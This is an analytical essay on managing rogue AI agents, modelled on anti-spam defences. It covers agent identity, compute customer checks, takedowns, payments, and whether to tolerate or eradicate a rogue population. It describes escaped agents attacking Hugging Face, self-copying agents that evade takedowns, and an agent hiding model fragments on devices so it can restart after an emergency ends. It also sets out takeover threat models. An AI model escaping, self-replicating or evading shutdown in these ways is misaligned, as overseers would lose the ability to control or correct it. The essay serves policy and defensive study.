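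A rogue agent might pass an identity check by stealing a signing key, as spammers steal the password of a bookshop's mail account. The operator can remove the stolen key from its web address, but websites keep accepting it until they refresh their stored copy. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that even a valid agent identity doesn't show whether a language model or a simple script is making the request.

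Few agents sign their requests so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent did. For 21, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI. Six used browser labels and home or local connections that made their traffic look like a person's, and the makers of one agent advertised that it browses "like a human".

Other identity schemes cover agents inside and between companies. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that an agent may run only briefly before another copy replaces it, so the schemes verify each running program and link it to the person or organisation it acts for. A rogue agent has no such person or organisation, so companies could refuse it, but only if they required the link.

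The schemes also lack a widely trusted organisation to issue the identities. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, compares the problem with the one that Let's Encrypt solved for secure websites by issuing free certificates automatically. Most of the web came to rely on such certificates, but nobody provides a similar service for agents. A company can issue identities to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents it doesn't control, and people who run an agent on their own computer have no obvious issuer.

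An issuer would also have to stop one operator from collecting identities in bulk. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or one person for every 88 agents. If identities are free, an agent can create many that recommend one another. Reid and colleagues suggest tying every agent to a verified person, which would show when many identities belong to the same person but would require an identity check for each person.

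That would burden people who have done nothing wrong. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their scheme reduces anonymity, and advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role rather than an individual. *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes a token that would let an agent use its owner's subscriptions without revealing the owner's identity. Neither idea helps a hobbyist whose agent is unknown. If websites start to favour agents from a few large companies, hobbyists will be in the same position as people who run small mail servers and can't get their messages into Outlook.

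### Reputation: customer checks for computing power

Cloud companies could check customers' identities before renting them processors. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

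On 19 November 2026, the department did bring into force a rule aimed at China and certain other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to export advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to give companies from those countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. Suppliers must ask about the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), they may also need to know who their customers' customers are.

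The rule could give cloud companies more practice in checking customers, but it would miss most rogue agents. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Each model in Air and colleagues' copying experiment needed only one or two comparable processors, so several hundred agents could fit below the threshold.

A threshold of one processor would catch more agents, but it would also require checks on every student or small company that rents one. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that broad identity checks would threaten privacy, restrict speech and discourage innovation. It also says regulators would struggle to distinguish risky security work from routine work, and some companies would avoid the field. The institute would first try heavier penalties, more enforcement and better computer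 security. Penalties can't deter an agent that nobody controls, but they may make companies more careful not to lose control of one. Better security would leave agents fewer computers to hijack.

Some model providers already check identities. The Swedish business news site Dagens PS reports in *AI-modeller klassas som vapen. Så drabbas svenska företag och användare* that since 8 July 2026 Anthropic has been able to demand a face scan and government identification from any user of its Claude models, and that users who refuse may lose their accounts. A rogue agent has no face or passport, so the check would stop it from opening an account in its own name. But it might take over an account whose owner had already passed the check, or get a person to help. People with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents, have fewer ways around the check.

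Customer checks seem easiest to justify for large amounts of computing power, where they affect few people. They are least useful against a single agent, and they do nothing about one running on a computer it has broken into.

### Takedowns: Joseph's three requirements

Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, explains in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that shutting off a rogue agent would require three things:

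1. tracing a harmful act to a rogue AI agent
2. locating the hardware it runs on and the person responsible for that hardware
3. having some way to force the hardware to shut down.

Joseph doubts that defenders could always meet these requirements. The agent might run in a country where American authorities have no practical power, or be spread over many hijacked computers like a botnet. It might use a decentralised platform that nobody is responsible for. It might run on privately owned servers and connect through Tor, a network that hides users' locations.

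Defenders can sometimes act before they know who or what is behind an attack. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) describes how hard it is to tell whether an attack comes from a person, an agent or both working together, but points out that defenders can often isolate a computer or revoke an account before settling that question. McColo's internet providers likewise disconnected it without first identifying every spammer who used it. Identifying the source matters more for holding someone responsible and for estimating how many rogue agents exist.

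How hard the other two requirements are depends largely on where the agent's model runs.

### Agents that depend on a model provider

Many agents don't contain a model. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, stores what is particular to each agent in a few text files totalling about 50 KB. It sends requests to a model, which often runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone can therefore copy an agent by copying its text files and starting OpenClaw on another computer.

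Copying only an agent's text files is far easier than copying a large model. Over a 10-megabit-per-second connection, 50 KB of text takes a small fraction of a second to transfer. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1,000 GB and would need more than nine days. An agent that copied only its text files could therefore spread quickly on cheap, ordinary servers.

Every copy would still need the provider's model to decide what to do next. By closing an account, the provider could disable all the copies that used it, without knowing where any of them ran. The provider's position is the closest counterpart to Gmail's in email, because everything the model reads and writes passes through the provider's servers.

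The provider first has to notice the rogue agent. This may be difficult, because customers' legitimate agents may also run day and night, and OpenAI took days to notice what its own agents had done to Hugging Face. The provider could ask an account's owner to confirm that the agent is still under control. This would catch agents that their owners had forgotten, but it would be less useful if the agent could answer in the owner's name.

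An agent that loses its account can also switch to another provider's model, if it has access to one. Providers would therefore have to warn one another, as mail server operators do through shared blocklists. If only one provider enforced the rules, the users it banned would move to its competitors.

### Agents that run open-weight models

An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has no model provider that can cut it off. If it rents a server, the hosting company can still shut the server down, much as hosts switched off the Grum botnet's control servers. The agent may have copies elsewhere, and a host that ignores complaints can protect it for a time.

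A rogue AI agent running on hijacked computers has no control server to seize, so the computers' owners have to find and remove it themselves. Shadowserver's counts of infected addresses suggest that this could take months.

Takedowns may also change the mix of agents. If model providers became good at cutting off the agents that depended on them, most of the remaining agents would run on open-weight models, which makes them harder to stop. The need for expensive processors currently limits their number, but this limit will weaken as smaller models improve.

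Companies can make takedowns less necessary by limiting an agent before they deploy it. Reid and colleagues recommend caps on how many copies it may start and how much it may spend. A cap that the provider enforces would stop the agent even if its owner lost control of it, while a cap in the agent's own software might be missing from its copies.

Reid and colleagues found no way to order a simultaneous halt of agents that have already spread across several companies' systems. They compare the missing mechanism to the circuit breakers that suspend trading on a stock exchange. An exchange can stop trading on its own market, but no company runs all the platforms that agents use. It is also unclear whether a company that triggered a general halt would be legally protected against claims from customers whose services it interrupted.

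Most of the domain registries joined the action against Necurs voluntarily, which shows that defenders can sometimes cooperate without a central authority. But every registry had an exact list of what to block. A request to shut down an unknown number of agents would be much harder to define.

### Payments: what an agent has to buy

A rogue agent that doesn't steal its resources has to pay for computing power and perhaps for access to a model. If a suitable processor costs $2 an hour, running one continuously costs about $1,440 a month. Storm's pharmacy advertisements earned $7.86 per million messages, so an agent would have to send about 183 million of them a month to cover that. Fraud might pay better, and an agent could have lower costs if it ran on a cheap server and used a provider's model.

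Payment companies have begun to identify purchases by agents. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two banks, according to Reid and colleagues. The cardholder authorises an agent to buy something, and the merchant and both banks can tell that the agent made the purchase. Visa and the payment company Stripe introduced similar services around the same time.

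These services mainly help banks to recognise agents that somebody has authorised. A rogue agent might still have its former owner's card, but the owner or the bank could cancel it. If the agent sold goods, it would need a bank to process its customers' card payments, as did the pharmacies that Visa put under pressure. If it only bought things, it would not need such a bank, and defenders would have to block its card or persuade its suppliers to refuse to sell to it.

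An agent could also pay in cryptocurrency. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, provides the best evidence of how well defenders can control such payments. Gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, but many then need an exchange to turn it into ordinary money. Exchanges in many countries must identify their customers, and investigators can follow most transactions because they are public. In 2021 the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid a gang 75 bitcoins, and the US Justice Department later recovered about 64 of them.

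Cryptocurrency exchanges that helped criminals were hard to eliminate. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Garantex in April 2022, but the exchange kept operating until police seized its websites in March 2025. Its customers then moved to a successor, Grinex. Pharmacies that advertised through spam had similarly moved to another bank when they lost one.

Pressure on cryptocurrency exchanges would probably affect a rogue agent less than a ransomware gang. The gang's members want ordinary money to buy houses and cars, but an agent could spend its cryptocurrency directly at a hosting company that accepts it. Defenders would then have to put pressure on the hosts willing to take cryptocurrency from anonymous customers. If all but a few hosts refused such customers, defenders could concentrate on the rest, as Visa did with the banks. This would have little effect on agents running on hijacked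 computers.

### Who gains by finding rogue agents?

Mailbox providers gained customers by blocking spam. Finding rogue agents offers most companies a smaller reward.

Websites want to recognise agents to limit their traffic or charge them for access, and Cloudflare earns money by helping. Both therefore have a reason to get better at detecting agents in general, but a website has little reason to investigate whether anyone controls an agent that behaves well and pays.

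Model providers and hosting companies lose money on agents that use stolen cards, so they have a reason to close those accounts. But a rogue agent that pays its bills brings in revenue, and closing accounts by mistake would drive customers away. A company whose own agent escaped would want to find it, but reporting the escape publicly could lead to a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI.

Owners of hijacked computers may have a stronger incentive to secure them against rogue AI than they had against spam. Someone whose home PC sent spam at night might not have noticed, but a company whose expensive processor is hijacked loses computing time it could have used or rented out. Its defences also protect other people, since they leave the AI population fewer machines on which to grow.

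Reid and colleagues conclude that no central party has the authority to issue identities to all agents on the open internet or to enforce a shutdown across organisations. Nobody can monitor the whole population either. Email also has no central authority, but mail operators had an immediate reason to adopt Spamhaus's lists, since every mail server receives spam. If rogue agents were rare, most companies would never knowingly encounter one and would have little reason to pay for a list of them.

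Governments could change these incentives by making companies liable for agents they lose. Tang and Saadé warn that platforms hosting agents might severely restrict what agents may do if the platforms carried all the responsibility. Governments could also make it safer for companies to share warnings. The main US law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats lapsed in September 2025 and was only temporarily extended to September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body could best organise identities for agents, but none has taken on the job.

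The table rates each counterpart by how well it would work against a rogue agent in late 2026.

| Defence against spam | Counterpart for rogue AI | Chokepoint | Operator | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | detecting agents by their behaviour | none that every agent must pass | websites, Cloudflare | weak, because rogue agents can look like legitimate ones |
| Sender reputation | signed identities | trusted operators' signatures | agent companies, websites | weak, because signing is voluntary and few agents do it |
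| Sender reputation | customer checks | rented processors | cloud companies, governments | weak for single agents, better for large groups |
| Takedown | closing model accounts | access to a commercial model | model providers | strong once a provider notices, until the agent finds another model |
| Takedown | shutting down rented servers | hosting | hosting companies, courts | moderate, and weaker where hosts or governments won't cooperate |
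| Takedown | cleaning hijacked computers | none | the computers' owners | weak and slow |
| Pressure on card payments | refusing agents' payments | cards, exchanges, hosts that take cryptocurrency | banks, exchanges, hosting companies | moderate for agents that pay, none for those that steal |

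## Should a suppressed rogue AI population be tolerated?

Tolerating a suppressed rogue AI population would make sense if the surviving agents could do only limited damage. If one agent or a small group could cause a catastrophe, keeping the number low might not be enough, and a few years without serious harm wouldn't show that people were safe. But removing every agent could take far more resources than suppression, and the most extreme methods could themselves be catastrophic.

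Tolerance doesn't mean leaving the agents alone. Mail providers accept that spam will always exist, but they still block nearly all of it.

### When is eradication worth the cost?

The economist Scott Barrett has compared eradication with control, or suppression, for infectious diseases. Eradication is worthwhile if removing the last cases costs less than all the future control and illness it prevents.

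Economists compare a single payment with yearly ones by converting the yearly payments into a lump sum. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $20 produces $1 a year forever, so a permanent saving of $1 a year is worth $20 today. Suppose suppressing a rogue AI population costs $2 billion a year and the surviving agents still do $1 billion of harm a year. Eradication would save $3 billion a year, so it would be worth paying up to $60 billion for it.

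This assumes that eradication works and lasts. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox, but defenders would have to keep looking for new rogue agents as long as people could start them from open-weight models or stored copies. If that surveillance cost $1.5 billion a year, eradication would save only the other $1.5 billion and be worth $30 billion. If it also had only a 50 per cent chance of success, it would be worth $15 billion. In general,

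value of trying = chance of success × (control + remaining harm − later surveillance) ÷ interest rate

where control, harm and surveillance are yearly amounts.

Eradication would also be hard to confirm. Smallpox caused a visible rash, but a stored model is just a set of files. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Developers make many copies of a model during ordinary training, so a developer that had deleted them all might still be unable to prove it to another country.

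### The case for living with rogue AI

Joshua Achiam was OpenAI's chief futurist from February 2026 until he left the company in July. In a post on X circulating by early September, he wrote that he wouldn't be very surprised if some rogue AIs already existed, and that there would be many within a few years. He thought any early ones were probably not very capable and wouldn't last long without a lot of human help. But according to Forbes' *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme*, he thinks models wouldn't have to be much more advanced than today's to support themselves.

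Achiam considers it wishful thinking to rely purely on containing AI or on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He wants people to estimate how many rogue AIs there will be and what resources they might have, and to work out how to detect and manage them. He doubts that rogue AIs would be as catastrophic as many predict. He writes that loss of control is "a matter of degree" and that rogue AIs would have to compete for resources with better-aligned ones.

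He also asks how rogue AIs could coerce anyone. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes his post at length and replies that rogue AIs could take over the software that runs payments, electricity grids or air traffic control. Competition from aligned AIs would do little to prevent such takeovers unless those AIs also defended the software.

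In an older post quoted in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, Achiam accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, posed existential risks. He rejected estimates of a 5 to 10 per cent or higher chance that it would "immediately and intentionally kill everyone", but that doesn't rule out slower or smaller disasters.

Joshua Joseph of Harvard also expects there to be many agents that no one controls and whose actions no one answers for. In his interview with Harvard Magazine, he suggests giving such agents a limited form of legal personhood. He sets aside whether they are conscious and compares the arrangement to the legal status of companies, which receive rights in exchange for obligations. People would need to find terms that they could offer and that agents would find worth accepting. He expects that without such a bargain, agents will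 take part in society destructively.

Email providers set rules for bulk senders, and many businesses accept them because they want to reach their customers and can't easily abandon their names. A rogue agent might accept comparable terms if they gave it a legal way to earn money and rent computers. But the threat of losing those rights would do little to deter an agent that could copy itself and start again under another name, and agents with no interest in legal work would not accept the terms at all.

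The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They would rather prepare society to limit damage and recover from it than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They also think that most defences against misuse should lie outside the AI model, as they already do against phishing. They weren't writing about managing a rogue population, but the same defences would protect against one.

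Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* draws a similar view from debates about environmental risk. Its two authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and require less sweeping measures than people think. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, but add that software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage.

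Resilience would be most valuable if it worked against even the most capable AI. *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts confining an AI at its source with stopping it when it tries to do harm. Defences at the target would also work against an AI that a hostile state or a criminal had sent, and even against open-weight models that nobody could recall. If these defences were good enough, the number of rogue agents would hardly matter. But every important target would need them, and according to the essay's title, building them is difficult.

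Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in an essay of 6 September, quoted by Willison (2026), that the need for defence is the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Such models could secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time. But OpenAI would profit from selling them, and each more capable model could do more damage if it escaped.

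Pachocki adds that the need for defence mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. According to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*, he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. He wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce minimum safety standards, and hopes companies will often slow down voluntarily until those standards exist. He expects to need defences against rogue agents but doesn't argue for tolerating them.

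### The case against tolerance

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his estimate that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with more to follow as AI became more powerful. He thought the Hugging Face attack would be easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

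Amodei wants the AI industry to slow down. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, 2026).

Other experts find his forecast far-fetched. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that he would find it more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate themselves on other systems. Air and colleagues had shown this in May, though only with smaller models and deliberately vulnerable targets. Thickstun also said the smartest current models need massive data centres just to run. Barnett disagrees, writing that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors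 to train, but that a single cluster of a few processors can then run it.

The largest open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte, according to Barnett. With 80 GB of memory per processor, storing one would take at least 13 processors. That is far more than a home PC has but far fewer than a data centre has, so expensive hardware would slow the spread of the best models but not prevent it.

Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Gulf News that the agents had done what they were trained to do and that the security of their test environments was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence. If they are right, better security at AI companies should prevent many escapes. But an agent that escaped because a company was negligent would be no easier to remove than one that got out through its own great skill.

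Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and used to be head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, warns of something worse than a botnet. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, presented by Christiano and Wiblin, he describes a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover, he means a world in which AI systems decide what happens and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the odds at roughly even. He stresses that no model or record of comparable events supports an exact number.

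Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack developed much as a takeover attempt would, but its agents didn't see humans as obstacles or aim to seize full control. He argues that shutting such a system down would be harder than it sounds. A takeover could also begin with agents inside a company, so removing every escaped agent wouldn't remove the danger he describes.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is closer to Achiam in accepting that some self-replicating models might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. But he objects that governments may be unable to correct a mistake. He rates the release of autonomous models as "almost impossible" to reverse, and says there is no reliable indicator of when governments are about to lose the ability to restrain AI.

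A tolerated population could also become more dangerous without growing. Its agents might switch to newer open-weight models, and people keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. He therefore proposes an international agreement under which governments would ban very large training runs, track advanced chips and restrict research that would undermine the ban. People could keep using existing models, which he doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous. The ban wouldn't remove rogue agents, but it would make them safer to tolerate by limiting how capable their models could become.

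### Why a quiet record proves little

A spam message that gets through usually wastes a few seconds of its recipient's time. A provider that misses a million messages can estimate the total harm with some confidence because each harm is small and they happen constantly. Harm from rogue agents might instead come almost entirely from one rare event.

Suppose that 1,000 agents survive and that each has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is

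1,000 × 0.000001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

This is much less than the roughly $20 billion a year that spam was costing in 2012. But the population has a 99.9 per cent chance of causing no such loss in a given year, and a 99 per cent chance of causing none in ten years. People would probably conclude that the agents were harmless, and they might cut the budget for suppressing them.

Defenders can learn little from a quiet decade, as the table shows. The last column gives the number of quiet years they would need to rule out the chance in the first column with 95 per cent confidence, assuming nothing else changed.

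| Chance of a $1 trillion loss in a year | Expected loss per year | Chance of ten quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 million | 99.9% | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | 99.0% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | $10 billion | 90.4% | about 300 |
| 10% | $100 billion | 34.9% | about 28 |

Bayes' rule, which spam filters use to weigh words, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose defenders think it equally likely that the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. The probability of ten quiet years is 99.0 per cent at the lower figure and 90.4 per cent at the higher one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Ten quiet years would therefore raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to 52 per cent, leaving a 48 per cent chance that the expected loss is ten times as high.

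The yearly chance of a loss is also unlikely to stay the same. If it started at 0.1 per cent and each agent became twice as dangerous every year, there would still be an 88 per cent chance of getting through the first seven years without a loss. In the eighth year alone, the chance of a loss would be about 12 per cent. Defenders who relied on their record would feel safest at that point, even though the danger had become serious.

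They could learn more from tests of what agents can do and from incidents that could have been much worse. The Hugging Face attack caused little economic damage, but it showed that hundreds of agents could work together on a target nobody had assigned them. They could also learn from accidents, such as the faulty update from one cybersecurity company that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in 2024. It showed that a failure at a single supplier can do damage in many places at once.

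How well suppression works depends on which agents survive it. In the example, every agent is equally dangerous, so removing 99 per cent of them cuts the expected loss by 99 per cent. But defenders would probably find the least capable agents first, just as filters catch the crudest spam. If ten of the 1,000 agents accounted for 90 per cent of the expected loss and defenders removed the other 990, the population would fall by 99 per cent but the expected loss would fall by only 10 per cent.

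Suppression would work better against the kind of harm Joseph expects, which comes from swarms of agents that pose little risk individually but become harmful in aggregate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe rises with the square of the population. Reducing 1,000 agents to 100 would then cut the expected loss by 99 per cent, from $1 billion to $10 million a year. Agents that depend on one another may also die out if their population falls below a critical size.

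All of these examples put the loss at $1 trillion, so they don't cover the takeover Christiano describes. People can rebuild after even a very expensive disaster, but they might never regain control after a takeover. Someone who thought a surviving population had a realistic chance of causing a takeover would have good reason to pay far more than the expected financial loss to remove it.

### What removal could cost

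Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it is impossible, no plan for removing the AI can help, so people have to prevent the situation. Otherwise, defenders should first contain the AI by cutting it off from the infrastructure it needs, then neutralise it so that it can't return. He proposes three levels of containment.

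| Level | Measures against a hostile AI | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | limited to a single data centre at most |
| 1 | shutting down groups of data centres, cutting network connections, disabling robots | serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 2 | shutting down electricity and production | billions of people could lose medical care, food or water |

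Level 2 could do more harm than many of the incidents it might stop, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control, and would require very strong evidence first. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this kind of crisis that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times. Participants acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

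Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND paper, examines measures that a government could in principle take quickly and on its own against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. It covers three options:

- **Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground can disable electronics over a wide area. Barnett notes that data centres with shielding might survive, and the pulse would also damage equipment that people depend on.
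- **Global internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers a complete shutdown particularly difficult, according to Gruetzemacher. A partial one would disrupt the agents, but they would probably keep spreading.
- **Specialised AI.** One type would hunt down and delete rogue agents. Another, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread quickly and compete with them for computing resources. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete successfully, and Gruetzemacher thinks the hunter would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting.

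World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so shutting down the internet for a month would cost about $830 billion if it reduced that month's output by 10 per cent. This is nearly 14 times the $60 billion that eradication was worth in the earlier example. With control costing $2 billion a year, the shutdown would pay for itself only if it removed every agent permanently and the chance of a $1 trillion loss without it were at least about 4 per cent a year, or 40 times the chance used in that example.

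A month would probably not be enough. Gruetzemacher warns that if defenders restore the infrastructure before neutralising the AI, the threat returns at nearly its former strength. He describes an agent that stores pieces of its model on many people's devices, along with a small program that monitors news reports. When they indicate that the emergency is over, the program reassembles the model and restarts it. The surest remedies would be to replace the affected equipment or keep it disconnected indefinitely. He doubts that governments would accept either unless the disaster had come close to threatening human survival.

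### Which agents could people tolerate?

Gruetzemacher classifies hostile AI by how capable it is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. The table adds a response to each type, based on the costs above.

| Type | Description | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | resists shutdown but is easy to contain | remove it when found, and don't search at any cost |
| Swarm | many simple agents, hard to eradicate because they copy themselves and adapt | suppress it, and tolerate what remains while the agents stay weak |
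| New escape | highly capable, but still dependent on computers that defenders can identify | remove it immediately, even at high cost |
| Entrenched | highly capable, widely embedded and prepared for countermeasures | contain it, and consider extreme measures if a catastrophe is imminent |

In the example with 1,000 agents, each agent's expected harm is $1 million a year. It would make sense to spend $100,000 to remove an agent that would otherwise run for another year, but not $10 million. Closing an account with a model provider costs very little, so there is no good reason to tolerate an agent that depends on one. Tolerance makes more sense for agents on hijacked computers, because those agents take longer to remove.

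The best time to act against a highly capable agent is soon after it escapes. It hasn't yet set up copies elsewhere, so defenders may be able to stop it by switching off one group of computers. If they wait for proof that it is dangerous, it may have spread so widely that only shutting down whole networks would stop it. Companies would have to detect and report an escape within hours or days, and OpenAI's record with Hugging Face suggests they aren't ready to.

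Defenders would often not know which type they faced, and a swarm of weak agents could change type if it obtained better models. Governments that chose to tolerate a population should therefore decide in advance what would end that policy, such as evidence that the agents had adopted a much more capable model or had begun to attack power companies. The population might still pass the point of no return before it reached the agreed limit, because, as Barnett points out, nobody knows how to measure in advance where that point lies. Governments would have to set the limit lower if they were less confident in their tests.

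Better protection for infrastructure would help under either policy. Gruetzemacher recommends human-controlled physical switches that can quickly shut down energy systems, and hardware that prevents autonomous machines from acting without valid cryptographic authorisation. He also recommends more secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity, so that people could survive a shutdown. These measures would limit the damage that surviving agents could do and make removing them less harmful to people. They wouldn't settle the disagreement between Achiam, who expects rogue agents to remain manageable, and Amodei and Christiano, who think that models capable of a catastrophe could be only months away.
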